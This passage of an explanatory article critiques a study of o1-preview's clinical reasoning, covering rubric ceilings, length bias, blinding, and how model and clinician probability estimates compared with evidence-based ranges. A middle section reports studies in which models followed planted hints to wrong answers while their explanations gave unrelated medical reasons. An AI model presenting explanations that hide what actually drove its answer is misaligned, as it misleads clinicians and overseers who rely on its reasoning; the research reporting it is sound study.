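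In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, called the evaluation "exemplary", partly because of its validated rubrics. Rodman had drawn a bolder conclusion from the 2024 study of GPT-4, which used the same scale. Mitchell quotes him as saying that AI "demonstrates real reasoning", maybe better than people's.

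A perfect R-IDEA score is weak evidence that the reasoning was correct. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed tools for grading a model's reasoning and concluded that R-IDEA measures how well someone has written reasoning down in a clinical note. This is a useful skill, and o1-preview was very good at it.

### No room above 10

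o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, so a newer model that scored 10 on all 80 would beat it on only two and tie on the rest. Under the exact form of McNemar's test, two wins and no losses give a P value of 0.5, and it takes at least six wins without a loss to get below 0.05. No later model can therefore show a significant improvement over o1-preview on this measure, however much better it reasons. Faisal thinks models have saturated the study's benchmarks generally.

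This doesn't weaken o1-preview's lead over the physicians. If anything, the ceiling could hide part of the lead, since an outstanding response gets the same 10 points as an adequate one. For the same reason, the 78 perfect responses may differ a lot in quality. An explanation gets full marks if it includes two findings, whether they settle the diagnosis or are barely relevant to it.

### Does the scale reward writing more?

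allenlimd's letter to *Science* argues that the study's rubrics favor long, comprehensive answers over focused ones. Its detailed evidence comes from other experiments. For the NEJM case conferences, graders used the Bond score, which gives a differential full credit if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in it, and the prompt told o1-preview that the list could be any length. On 101 of those cases, the model's first choice was right 66.3% of the time, but the right diagnosis was among its first ten 81.2% of the time.

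The management cases are a clearer example. One question, about a patient who was losing weight without trying, had 22 items worth a total of 19 points. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford enough food. No item subtracted points, so a doctor who ordered everything would have scored very well.

R-IDEA caps the points in each domain, so the score can't keep rising with length as it does in the management cases. A list of ten ranked diagnoses earns at most two points, and a fifth supporting finding adds none. The invented note about the torn aorta earned all 10 points in 64 words. The letter's argument therefore applies only partly to R-IDEA.

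The advantage of never leaving anything out does carry over. The prompt asked o1-preview for everything that R-IDEA measures, and the model could supply it at every stage of every case. A physician writing about the same patient for the fourth time might not repeat why pneumonia is unlikely, having already explained it or thinking it obvious. The physician loses two points for this, even if their reasoning is excellent. A longer answer is also more likely to include two findings that a grader will accept.

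Later attempts to automate the scale show how much it depends on wording. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* describes software that rates two parts of R-IDEA. Researchers developed it using resident notes in which they had marked diagnoses, diagnostic categories, words that rank a diagnosis, clinical data, and terms that link the data to a diagnosis. Someone could find all five in a note without knowing whether the diagnosis was right.

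A doctor who doesn't explain the alternatives has still written a worse note, because the next doctor can't use reasoning that wasn't written down. The physicians therefore deserved their lower scores as grades for their notes, but the scores are less convincing evidence that they reasoned worse.

Adjusting for answer length would have helped separate the two. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the trial that supplied the physicians' answers to the management cases, includes this adjustment in its supplement. The o1 preprint's methods section doesn't mention one for the R-IDEA scores.

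The letter also compares the experiments and argues that o1-preview's lead is largest where the rubric rewards listing and small or absent where it rewards focused judgment. It counts the cannot-miss diagnoses as focused judgment, but that measure rewards listing more directly than R-IDEA does, because a longer list can only raise the score. If o1-preview's success came mainly from long lists, it should have done especially well on the cannot-miss diagnoses, and it didn't. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence against the letter's argument.

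The letter also cites the six diagnostic vignettes as an example, where o1-preview did not significantly outscore physicians who used conventional resources. Its estimated lead of 20.2 percentage points was not small, but it was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9.

### Different graders and different years

Graders may be more lenient if they know an answer comes from an impressive new model, and blinding normally protects against this. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* describes blinding only for the emergency room experiment. There, one program extracted the disease names from each answer, another spelled out the abbreviations, and the graders saw a plain list of up to five diagnoses. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, each of the two graders answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time.

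That method would not have worked for R-IDEA because it strips out the summary and the justification, which are most of what the scale grades. Ling and Jain also scored only o1-preview's responses, so there was no difference in authorship to conceal. The researchers could have mixed in a sample of the physicians' answers from 2024. Even if the style had revealed who wrote some of them, this would have shown whether Ling and Jain were more generous than the earlier graders.

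Generous grading can't explain all of o1-preview's lead over the attendings, though. Even if Ling and Jain had scored each of the attendings' responses three points higher than the earlier graders did, at least a quarter would still have fallen short of full marks. Some of the scale's criteria also leave graders little discretion, such as whether a response explicitly ranks its diagnoses.

Some physicians may also have written less than they would have on a ward, because no colleague was relying on the note. The model doesn't get bored or hurry to finish. This difference might account for some of the shortest answers, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

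### Does the explanation match what produced the answer?

Ling and Jain graded o1-preview's finished answers, not the hidden working behind them. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and an unfaithful explanation can still be medically sound. A student who copies a diagnosis from a neighbor can write a good argument for it, but the teacher can't judge from that argument how the student would do alone.

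*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models got between 86% and 92% of the unaltered questions right. The researchers then added a hint to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did and instead gave medical reasons for an answer that had usually come from the hint.

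In another experiment, the models had to explain their answers in up to five steps and quote the part of the question that each step relied on. Afolabi and colleagues blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, but the models may still have needed the evidence they cited, because a good diagnosis often rests on several findings. A doctor who suspects a torn aorta because of the blood pressure and the X-ray will still suspect it without the X-ray. The researchers accept that removing one passage at a time gives a lower bound on how much the evidence mattered.

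The models did not, however, start to favor B when the researchers gave them a subtler cue, three example questions that all had B as the correct answer.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the medical content of exam questions. In one question, they asked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model gave the same answer, and its explanation still discussed the acute form. Across the 11 models whose explanations they could read, 72.9% of edits to the patient's age or sex, a negation, or the severity of the illness left the answer unchanged and were not reflected in the explanation.

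The figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. So the models were mostly right to keep their answers, and an explanation can reasonably leave out a detail that makes no difference. Most of the 11 models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Training a model to write out its working didn't reliably fix the problem. The rate was 51% for a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but 80% for another small reasoning model.

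*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that in clinical questions, explanations were often less faithful for correct answers than for incorrect ones. This may be because a model that recognizes a familiar disease at once doesn't need the evidence it then sets out.

None of these experiments tested o1-preview, and the NEJM Healer prompts contained no planted hints. The results show that a model can write a convincing medical argument for an answer it reached some other way, but not that o1-preview did so in its 78 perfect responses.

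How the model reached its diagnosis may not matter much to a colleague who reads the note, because the colleague can check the findings against the patient and judge whether they support the diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat written reasoning as something to grade in its own right. They add that medical educators already had trouble treating what people write as an account of how they think, so the scale never measured the physicians' thought processes either. How the model reaches its answers matters more to someone who wants to predict what it will do next. A supervisor who reads a resident's well-argued notes for a month can reasonably trust that resident with a new patient. But if the model's arguments don't reflect what drives its answers, 78 good ones are a poor guide to how it will handle an unusual case.

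### Tidy cases

Brodeur and colleagues write in *Science*, in a passage that allenlimd quotes, that existing benchmarks "may therefore overstate the performance of AI models" on the messy data of everyday practice. Narang explains that clinicians have cleaned up the cases and that many of the questions were originally written for teaching. Rodman told Narang that language models are very good at integrating information "that a physician curates", but not at all good at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient or calling people to find out more.

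R-IDEA points are easier to earn on tidy cases. A teaching case has to contain findings for and against the main diagnoses so that students can learn from it. In a hospital record, those findings may be missing or buried among years of notes, and a later entry may correct an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues point out that R-IDEA doesn't test reasoning across a series of records. They also cite work by Alaa and colleagues (2025), who found that a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real clinical cases.

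The physicians had the same tidy cases, so the tidiness can't easily explain why o1-preview outscored them. The finished o1 also did well with unedited records in the emergency room experiment, which is somewhat reassuring. But the study never graded a model's written reasoning based on an unedited hospital record.

A model could also do well on a published case because it had seen the case in training. The researchers checked for this in the NEJM case conferences by comparing o1-preview's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff, and found no significant difference. The preprint doesn't describe a similar check for the NEJM Healer cases.

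### Newer tests of whether the reasoning is right

Later studies, often of newer models, have graded the content of models' reasoning. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, four kidney specialists broke clinical reasoning into nine steps and scored each step as incorrect, reasonable but suboptimal, or correct. They did this for nine cases and four models, including OpenAI's o3, without knowing which model had written what. The R-IDEA result lacks this kind of grading, in which a confident argument for the wrong disease would score badly.

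Another option is to rate completeness and correctness separately. *Intelligence without intuition*, a pilot study on physiotherapy for low-back pain, did this for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the final diagnosis, all three models had a median rating of 8 on both measures, which the raters' scale labels "competent". The models did not sacrifice correctness for completeness, at least in this one common condition.

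Models have done less well on harder tests. Rao and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 standardized cases in stages, much as in NEJM Healer. Given all the information, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, but they performed poorly at the earlier steps. Jiang and colleagues describe the typical failure as premature closure, in which the models settled on one disease while several were still possible.

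This seems to conflict with o1-preview's full marks on nearly every response, including those written at triage, probably because the two studies graded different things. A model can name and rank diseases clearly, which is all R-IDEA requires of a differential, and still omit one it should have considered, as o1-preview sometimes did with the cannot-miss diagnoses.

Ismail and colleagues (2026) wrote five deliberately difficult scenarios with 184 criteria in total, and weighted each criterion by its importance to the patient's safety. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the most critical ones. For more than half of these critical criteria, no model succeeded. Because the scenarios were meant to be hard, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary cases, but they show that a model can look thorough on an unweighted checklist while missing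 the criteria that matter most for safety.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give each piece of evidence the right weight. They used script concordance tests, in which the test-taker gets a suspected diagnosis and a new finding, then rates how much the finding raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. The score depends on how closely the answer matches those of an expert panel. On 750 questions, ten models, including some built for reasoning, scored well below their usual level on multiple-choice exams. The models chose the extremes too often and "no change" too rarely. An R-IDEA grader would not catch this fault, because a finding earns its point whether the writer treats it as weak evidence or as proof.

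## What probabilities were to be estimated, and how were the right answers set?

In the probability task, o1-preview had to give a number for the chance of disease before and after a test, as hundreds of clinicians had done. By contrast, a doctor who writes that pneumonia is "likely" gets the same R-IDEA points whether the doctor means a 55% chance or a 95% chance.

Nearly all tests are sometimes wrong, so a result changes the probability of disease but doesn't establish for certain whether the patient has it. The new probability depends on how often the test is wrong and how likely the disease was before the test. That earlier likelihood is easy to forget when the result is positive.

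### A positive result and a 2% chance

The pretest probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before the test. For someone without symptoms, it is roughly the prevalence, the share of similar people who have the disease. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The posttest probability is the chance of disease once the doctor knows the result.

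Morgan and colleagues included a short puzzle about these figures in their survey of primary care practitioners. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If someone tests positive, what is the chance that they have the disease?

If 1,000 people take the test, one of them has the disease, and that person tests positive because the sensitivity is 100%. Of the 999 healthy people, 95% test negative and the other 5%, about 50 people, test positive by mistake. Only one of the about 51 people who test positive has the disease, so the chance of disease after a positive result is 1 in 51, or about 2%. After a negative result, the chance is zero because the test never misses the disease.

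The median practitioner estimated a 95% chance of disease after a positive result and a 5% chance after a negative one. At least three quarters of respondents put the chance after a positive result at 95% or higher. Most of them probably mistook the specificity for the answer. But specificity is how often healthy people test negative, and the question was how often people who test positive are ill. Healthy people outnumber the ill by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than true positives.

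Researchers asked physicians the same question in 1978 and 2014, and the typical answer was the same wrong one. Arjun Manrai, a senior author of the o1 study, was the first author of the 2014 paper. Morgan, Meyer and Korenstein recommend teaching doctors with natural frequencies, which are counts of people, like those above, in *Improved diagnostic accuracy through probability-based diagnosis* (2022), a brief for the US health research agency AHRQ. They argue that the calculations medical students mostly learn, which use percentages in a table, are hard to apply to patients.

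### Likelihood ratios

The calculation is shorter with odds, which divide the chance that a patient has the disease by the chance that they don't. A probability of 25% means odds of 25 to 75, or 0.33. A test result multiplies these odds by a fixed factor, the likelihood ratio:

posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The ratio comes from the test's accuracy:

- after a positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
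- after a negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A ratio above 1 makes the disease more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves its probability unchanged. In the puzzle, the ratio for a positive result is 100% divided by 5%, or 20. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises them from 1:999 to 20:999, which is again a probability of about 2%. The positive result was strong evidence, but the disease was so rare that it remained unlikely. Multiplying the odds by this ratio is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence.

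One of the patients in the survey has suspected pneumonia. An expert panel put her chance of having it at 25% to 42% before a chest X-ray, and the likelihood ratio of a positive X-ray at 2.57. The two ends of the range work out as follows:

- From 25%: the odds are 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333. Multiplied by 2.57, they become 0.857, and 0.857 / 1.857 = 46%.
- From 42%: the odds are 0.42 / 0.58 = 0.724. Multiplied by 2.57, they become 1.861, and 1.861 / 2.861 = 65%.

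The reference range after a positive X-ray is therefore 46% to 65%. For a negative X-ray, the ratio is 0.33, and the same steps give 10% to 19%. So a positive X-ray still leaves at least a one in three chance that this patient doesn't have pneumonia, and a negative one doesn't rule pneumonia out.

### Four patients and a puzzle

The four patients are typical of what a primary care clinic sees:

- A previously healthy 35-year-old woman who smokes has had five days of fatigue, a cough that brings up phlegm, worsening shortness of breath and a temperature of up to 38.9°C. Her heart rate is 105, and her breath sounds are faint over the lower right lung. The test for pneumonia is a chest X-ray.
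- A 45-year-old woman without symptoms or specific risk factors comes in for an annual visit. The test for breast cancer is a mammogram.
- A 43-year-old woman who has not reached menopause has atypical chest pain, meaning pain that doesn't follow the usual pattern of heart disease. Her ECG, vital signs and examination are normal, and she has no risk factors. An exercise stress test looks for cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle.
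- A 65-year-old man who has come about his osteoarthritis mentions that his urine smells foul. It doesn't hurt to urinate and he has no difficulty doing so, but a dipstick shows a trace of blood. A urine culture is the test for a urinary tract infection.

Survey respondents estimated each patient's probability of having the disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives the panel's answers and the likelihood ratios they are based on.

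| Disease and test | Before the test | Ratio if positive | After a positive result | Ratio if negative | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42% | 2.57 | 46–65% | 0.33 | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 13–33 | 3–9% | 0.05–0.24 | below 0.05% |
| Cardiac ischemia, stress test | 1–4.4% | 2.03–2.65 | 2–11% | 0.51–0.56 | 0.43–2.5% |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 0–1% | 9 | 0–8.3% | 0.11 | 0–0.11% |

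A positive mammogram is much stronger evidence than a positive stress test, but the two women have a similar chance of disease after a positive result because breast cancer was much less likely before testing.

In the urine case, the panel's figure stays below 10% even after a positive culture. A culture can show that there are bacteria in the urine, but doctors distinguish bacteria without symptoms, called asymptomatic bacteriuria, from an infection. Rodman and colleagues point out that the question presented the case as a urinary tract infection. Some clinicians recognized that this description was misleading.

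Brodeur and colleagues refer to five cases on primary care topics, but the results table in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* covers only these four patients. The fifth case is the puzzle about the disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. Morgan and colleagues call it a "hypothetical testing situation" in their results, and Rodman and colleagues kept it as the fifth case when they tested GPT-4. It involves no patient or particular disease, so it is hardly a primary care topic. According to the preprint's methods section, o1-preview also answered the puzzle, but the table omits its answers.

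The puzzle also tests a different skill from the patient cases. It gives the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, so anyone who knows the formula can calculate the exact answer. The patient cases give none of these, so to answer well, a clinician or model has to know roughly how common the disease is in similar patients and how accurate the test is, then combine the two. Someone could therefore do well on either task and badly on the other.

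### Disease now, not health later

In this task, "before" and "after" refer to what the doctor knows, not to stages of an illness. The woman with the cough either has pneumonia on the day of her X-ray or doesn't, and the X-ray only changes how confident her doctor should be that she has it.

The questions asked how likely it was that the patient had a disease at the time, not whether the patient would recover, get worse or need a hospital bed. Those are questions of prognosis, and their answers can be very different. For example, a patient can have a high chance of having pneumonia and an excellent chance of recovering from it. Likewise, the question about the 45-year-old was whether she has breast cancer now, and her chance of developing it at some point in her life is much higher than 0.3%. Good answers to these questions would therefore not show how well o1-preview can predict the course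 of a disease.

### Where the reference ranges came from

Because the patients are invented, the right answers had to come from research on similar people. Morgan and colleagues finished writing the survey before they searched the medical literature for each pretest probability, sensitivity and specificity. This order kept them from choosing patients to suit convenient numbers, but it meant they had to find studies of people who resembled those patients.

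They looked first for recent, high-quality systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, and meta-analyses, which combine the results. If important studies had appeared since an older review or meta-analysis, they considered both. If there were no reviews or meta-analyses, they used studies that recent guidelines commonly cited and agreed on weighted averages. A panel of physicians then heard the evidence, asked questions and settled on the answers by consensus. The panel was not independent, because its members were overseeing the study.

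The posttest ranges seem to come from the pretest probabilities and likelihood ratios rather than from separate research. Combining the lowest pretest probability with the lowest likelihood ratio, and the highest with the highest, reproduces six of the eight ranges after rounding, and the other two are close. For a negative mammogram, for example, this calculation gives 0.01% to 0.07%, and the panel's answer is "below 0.05%". So if the panel set a pretest range too low, both posttest ranges for that patient would also be too low.

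The survey also reduced every test to a positive or negative result. A mammogram might show a smooth-edged spot or a mass with spikes radiating from it, and the second is much more worrying. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly abnormal result would be more specific for disease, but the published accuracy figures mostly don't separate strongly abnormal results from mildly abnormal ones. A clinician who pictured an alarming image when reading "positive" would reasonably have given a higher probability than the panel.

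### Two ways to go wrong

The respondents overestimated the chance of disease for all four patients, both before the test and after a positive or negative result. A posttest estimate can be too high because the respondent's pretest estimate was too high or because they read too much into the result. To separate these errors, Morgan and colleagues divided each respondent's posttest odds by their pretest odds. This gave an imputed likelihood ratio, the factor by which the respondent had changed the odds, knowingly or not.

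The pneumonia estimates after a positive X-ray were too high mainly because the estimates before it were too high. The median estimate was 80% before the X-ray and 95% after a positive one. Starting at 80% and correctly applying the panel's ratio of 2.57 would still have given 91%, far above the reference range.

With the stress test, the bigger error was in interpreting the result. The median estimate rose from 10% to 70% after a positive test, which implies a likelihood ratio of 21. The literature supports a ratio of at most 2.65, which would have raised the estimate to only about 23%. According to the AHRQ brief, an almost identical patient, a 40-year-old woman with nonspecific chest pain and no risk factors, probably doesn't have coronary artery disease even if her stress test is abnormal.

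After a negative mammogram, the median imputed ratio was 1.0, meaning the typical respondent didn't lower the estimate. A negative mammogram should cut the odds to a quarter or less.

For the urine culture, the median imputed ratios were 9.0 and 0.1, almost exactly the same as the panel's. This could mean that practitioners understand the test well, but Morgan and colleagues warn that the close match for pneumonia and urinary infections could be an artifact, because people who start with a high estimate have little room to raise it. Odds are infinite at 100%, so the researchers changed answers of 100% to 99.9%. A person who went from 90% to 100% therefore gets a ratio of 111, but would have got 1,111 if the researchers had used 99.99%. This choice affects the medians less than the extreme values.

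Morgan and colleagues mostly blame the pretest estimates. Some respondents may never have thought in probabilities. One told the researchers that estimating a probability "isn't how you do medicine". The researchers also cite earlier work in which only 10% of practitioners went on to reason with probabilities after first recognizing a pattern. The survey made everyone state a pretest probability before interpreting the test, which may not be how they normally work.

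### Who answered the survey?

Morgan and colleagues offered the survey to 723 practitioners. Of the 585 who returned it, 553 had answered all the necessary questions. The team had first tested the survey on 10 practitioners to check that the questions were clear. It took about 20 minutes, and respondents could not look anything up. They received a $50 gift card if their employers allowed it.

Brodeur and colleagues call the 553 a "nationally representative sample", which normally means people chosen to mirror the whole country, for example by drawing names at random from a national register. Morgan and colleagues did not choose people this way. They ran the survey from Baltimore, San Antonio and Portland, Oregon. They contacted the leaders of group practices and residency programs, introduced the study by email or at a practice meeting, and then approached individual practitioners.

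The full text by Morgan and colleagues lists seven US states and the District of Columbia, though the abstract says eight states. The list does not include California or any state in New England or the Midwest. More than half of the invitations, 390 of 723, went to Maryland and the surrounding region. Respondents could name more than one type of practice, and of their 633 answers, 343 were academic, 141 were with the Department of Veterans Affairs and only seven were rural. Just over half of the respondents were residents. The median age was 32, and the median time in practice was three years.

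Daniel Morgan, the survey's first author, and his colleagues didn't claim that it was nationally representative. They said they wanted results that would generalize across the enrollment sites. In Healio's *Primary care providers overestimate likelihood of disease before, after certain tests* (2021), Morgan said that a nationwide study would produce results "fairly close" to theirs, which implies that this was not one. Rodman and colleagues called it a "national survey" in 2023, and in *Science* it was described as nationally representative. Morgan is an author of the survey paper and both later papers, so unfamiliarity with the survey is unlikely to explain the change.

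More than three quarters of the people invited completed the survey, so the results don't come only from the few who were interested in probability. Residents, attendings, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants all overestimated the probability of disease, and the differences between these groups were small compared with how far they all were from the evidence-based answers. But doctors in teaching hospitals often see sicker patients than a typical clinic does, and Morgan and colleagues suggest that this may have pushed the estimates up. The survey is therefore good evidence that these practitioners overestimated disease, but weaker evidence for how far off the average American primary care doctor would be, and so for the size of any gap between that doctor and a model.

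### Family physicians in Istanbul

A later survey in Turkey makes it less likely that only young American doctors overestimate. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, invited all 613 primary care physicians in five districts of Istanbul and interviewed 414 of them face to face between November 2021 and March 2022. On average, those interviewed were about 43 years old and had 17 years of professional experience.

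The researchers adapted Morgan's scenarios to local practice. They kept breast cancer, pneumonia and urinary tract infection, dropped the stress test, and added cervical cancer, colorectal cancer and COVID-19. They asked the same three questions about each patient, which gave 18 estimates. The median answer was too high on all of them. For example, the physicians put the chance of breast cancer at 10% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. On the hypothetical question, their median answers were 95% and 5%, the same as in the American survey.

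The errors varied greatly in size. After a positive COVID-19 test, the physicians' median estimate was 99%, only 3.6 percentage points above the reference answer of 95.4%. After a negative test for cervical cancer, they estimated 5% and the reference answer was 0.0032%, a difference of more than a thousandfold. That ratio is so large partly because the reference answer is close to zero. In percentage points, the physicians were much further off about cervical cancer after a positive test, when they estimated 50% and the reference answer was 0.14%.

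Some of the Turkish reference answers are doubtful. Ataç and colleagues give the chance of COVID-19 as 45% to 56% before the test and 0.04% after a negative one. Both can be right only if the test misses fewer than 1 infection in 2,000, and real swab tests miss far more. The 0.04% may be a proportion (0.04) mislabeled as a percentage, in which case the right answer would be 4%. The physicians' median estimate of 50% would still be much too high.

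The two surveys also differ on the chest X-ray. Both teams worked from published evidence, but the Turkish reference answers for pneumonia, 5% before the X-ray and 6.2% after a positive one, imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, half the American panel's figure. The different starting probabilities may be reasonable because the scenarios were not identical, but a likelihood ratio is supposed to describe the test. The physicians' median estimate after a positive X-ray was 85%, well above both teams' answers.

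## How close were o1-preview's estimates?

For each of the survey's questions, Brodeur and colleagues had 100 answers from o1-preview, 100 from GPT-4 and 553 from clinicians. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its estimate may be 60% in one run and 70% in the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and both models ran at the default value of 1.

The June 2025 version of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* gives each group's median estimate for every question about the four patients, along with the range covered by the middle half of the answers and two measures of error.

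### Two measures of error

The mean absolute error is the average distance, in percentage points, between the estimates and the right answer. If the right answer is 10% and three people say 5%, 10% and 60%, they are off by 5, 0 and 50 points, and the mean absolute error is about 18 points. The expert panel set ranges, not single answers, and the published errors match distances from the middle of each range. For pneumonia before the X-ray, the range is 25% to 42% and the middle is 33.5%, so an estimate of 42% counts as 8.5 points off even though it lies within the range.

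The mean absolute percentage error divides each of these distances by the right answer, so it becomes very large when the right answer is close to zero. After a negative mammogram, the panel's answer was "below 0.05%", and the middle of that range is 0.025%. A clinician who says 5% is off by only about 5 points, but that is 199 times the right answer, an error of 19,900%. The clinicians' mean error on this question was 11.3 points, or more than 45,000%. After a positive chest X-ray, their mean error was over three times as large, at 38.5 points, but the percentage error was only 69%. For the puzzle, where the right answer after a negative result is zero, Rodman and colleagues list the clinicians' percentage error as infinite.

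The percentage version can also penalize overestimates more than underestimates, because an estimate can be at most 100% too low but any amount too high. Percentage points are easier to interpret, but they can make a serious mistake about a rare disease look trivial. A clinician who puts a healthy 45-year-old's chance of breast cancer at 5% is off by less than 5 percentage points, but the estimate is about 20 times too high.

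### The twelve estimates

The table gives each group's median estimate, with its mean absolute error in percentage points in brackets.

| Estimate | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 70% (31.6) | 72% (39.5) | 80% (47.7) |
| After positive X-ray | 46–65% | 94.9% (37.5) | 95% (38.5) | 95% (38.5) |
| After negative X-ray | 10–19% | 28.5% (14.8) | 25% (10.7) | 50% (39.9) |
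| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% (0.2) | 1.4% (1.2) | 5% (8.5) |
| After positive mammogram | 3–9% | 2.8% (3.5) | 7.8% (4.4) | 50% (47.6) |
| After negative mammogram | below 0.05% | 0.1% (0.1) | 0.2% (0.2) | 5% (11.3) |
| Cardiac ischemia, before stress test | 1–4.4% | 5% (2.4) | 2.5% (1.3) | 10% (11.9) |
| After positive stress test | 2–11% | 10.9% (5.7) | 68.7% (56.5) | 70% (56.3) |
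| After negative stress test | 0.4–2.5% | 2% (1.0) | 5% (4.0) | 5% (8.6) |
| Urinary tract infection, before culture | 0–1% | 15% (13.8) | 25.6% (26.2) | 20% (32.4) |
| After positive culture | 0–8.3% | 90% (78.2) | 90% (87.8) | 80% (62.2) |
| After negative culture | 0–0.1% | 1% (1.8) | 5% (7.3) | 5% (11.8) |

In the table, o1-preview had a smaller mean error than the clinicians on 11 of the 12 estimates and a smaller one than GPT-4 on 10. But its median was inside the reference range, which the panel considered correct, on only three: breast cancer before the mammogram, and cardiac ischemia after a positive or negative stress test. GPT-4's median was inside the range on two, and the clinicians' on none. Two of o1-preview's misses were narrow, at 2.8% against a range of 3% to 9% and at 5% against a range of 1% to 4.4%.

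The mean error across all 12 questions is about 16 points for o1-preview, 23 for GPT-4 and 31 for the clinicians. More than three quarters of o1-preview's total error comes from three estimates: the one after a positive urine culture, and the ones for pneumonia before the X-ray and after a positive X-ray. More than half of its improvement on GPT-4 comes from the question about the positive stress test. Without that question, the averages would be about 17 points for o1-preview and 20 for GPT-4.

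More than half of the clinicians were residents, which raises the question of whether o1-preview's lead depended on their inexperience. It doesn't seem to. Morgan and colleagues also reported medians for attendings alone, and o1-preview's median was closer to the evidence than theirs on ten estimates and the same on the other two. (One of the ten is the positive X-ray, where the difference was 0.1 points.)

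### The stress test and the mammogram

o1-preview's clearest success was the 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain. After a positive stress test, its median estimate was 10.9%, just inside the range of 2% to 11%, while GPT-4 and the clinicians were at about 70%. In other words, o1-preview put her chance of cardiac ischemia at about one in nine, and the others put it at more than two in three. The middle half of o1-preview's answers ran from 6% to 13.5%, so a good number were somewhat too high, but very few can have been anywhere near 70%.

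For this patient, GPT-4's median estimate before the test was 2.5%, closer to the middle of the range than o1-preview's 5%, but it then went wrong on both test results. After a negative result its median was 5%, twice what it had been before the test, although a negative result should lower the chance of disease. These are medians over many runs, so they show that GPT-4's typical answers were inconsistent, but they don't prove that it raised its estimate within any single run.

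o1-preview's median estimate of the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was far closer to the reference range than the clinicians' was. The evidence supports a probability of about 3% to 9%. The clinicians' median was 50%, and o1-preview's was about 2.8%, the only one of the 36 medians in the table that falls below its reference range. At least a quarter of o1-preview's answers to this question were 1.2% or lower, less than half the low end of the range.

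GPT-4's median of 7.8% was inside the range, but its mean error of 4.4 points was larger than o1-preview's. Half of GPT-4's answers were between 7% and 7.8%, less than 2 points from the middle of the range, so a minority of its answers must have been much too high.

### The urine culture and the chest X-ray

o1-preview's worst result was the 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine. After a positive culture, its median estimate of a urinary tract infection was 90%, and the panel's answer was at most 8.3%. This is also the one estimate on which the clinicians had a smaller mean error, 62.2 points against 78.2.

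Most clinicians also estimated far too high, with a median of 80%. Their average was closer to the correct figure because at least a quarter of them answered 30% or lower, while the middle half of o1-preview's answers ran from 77% to 95%. Experience didn't help the clinicians here, as the attendings' median was 90%, the same as both models', and the residents' was 77.5%.

Rodman and colleagues had seen the same failure in GPT-4 and thought it had probably accepted the question's misleading label of a urinary tract infection. That can explain only part of the error, because a model that simply accepted the diagnosis would have started far higher than these two did. Before the culture, GPT-4's median estimate was about 26% and o1-preview's was 15%, both still much too high. The larger jump came after the positive culture, when both models gave 90%.

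All three groups made a similar mistake with the pneumonia patient, overestimating the probability of disease before the X-ray. o1-preview's median was 70%, GPT-4's was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%, all well above the panel's upper limit of 42%. After a positive X-ray, all three were at about 95%. o1-preview's mean error was one point smaller than the clinicians', so one of its 11 "wins" is close to a tie. After a negative X-ray, o1-preview's 28.5% was much better than the clinicians' 50% but slightly worse than GPT-4's 25%.

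After a positive X-ray, the middle half of o1-preview's pneumonia estimates lay between 92.2% and 95%. The model was consistently wrong, so averaging a thousand runs instead of a hundred would probably not have made the estimate much more accurate. The study doesn't explain why the models and the clinicians made such similar errors. It may be partly because models learn from text that physicians have written.

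### A bad start or a bad update?

The medians are enough for a rough version of the imputed likelihood ratios that Morgan and colleagues calculated for the clinicians. For the positive stress test, o1-preview went from 5% to 10.9%:

- before: 5 / 95 = 0.053
- after: 10.9 / 89.1 = 0.122
- implied likelihood ratio: 0.122 / 0.053 = 2.3

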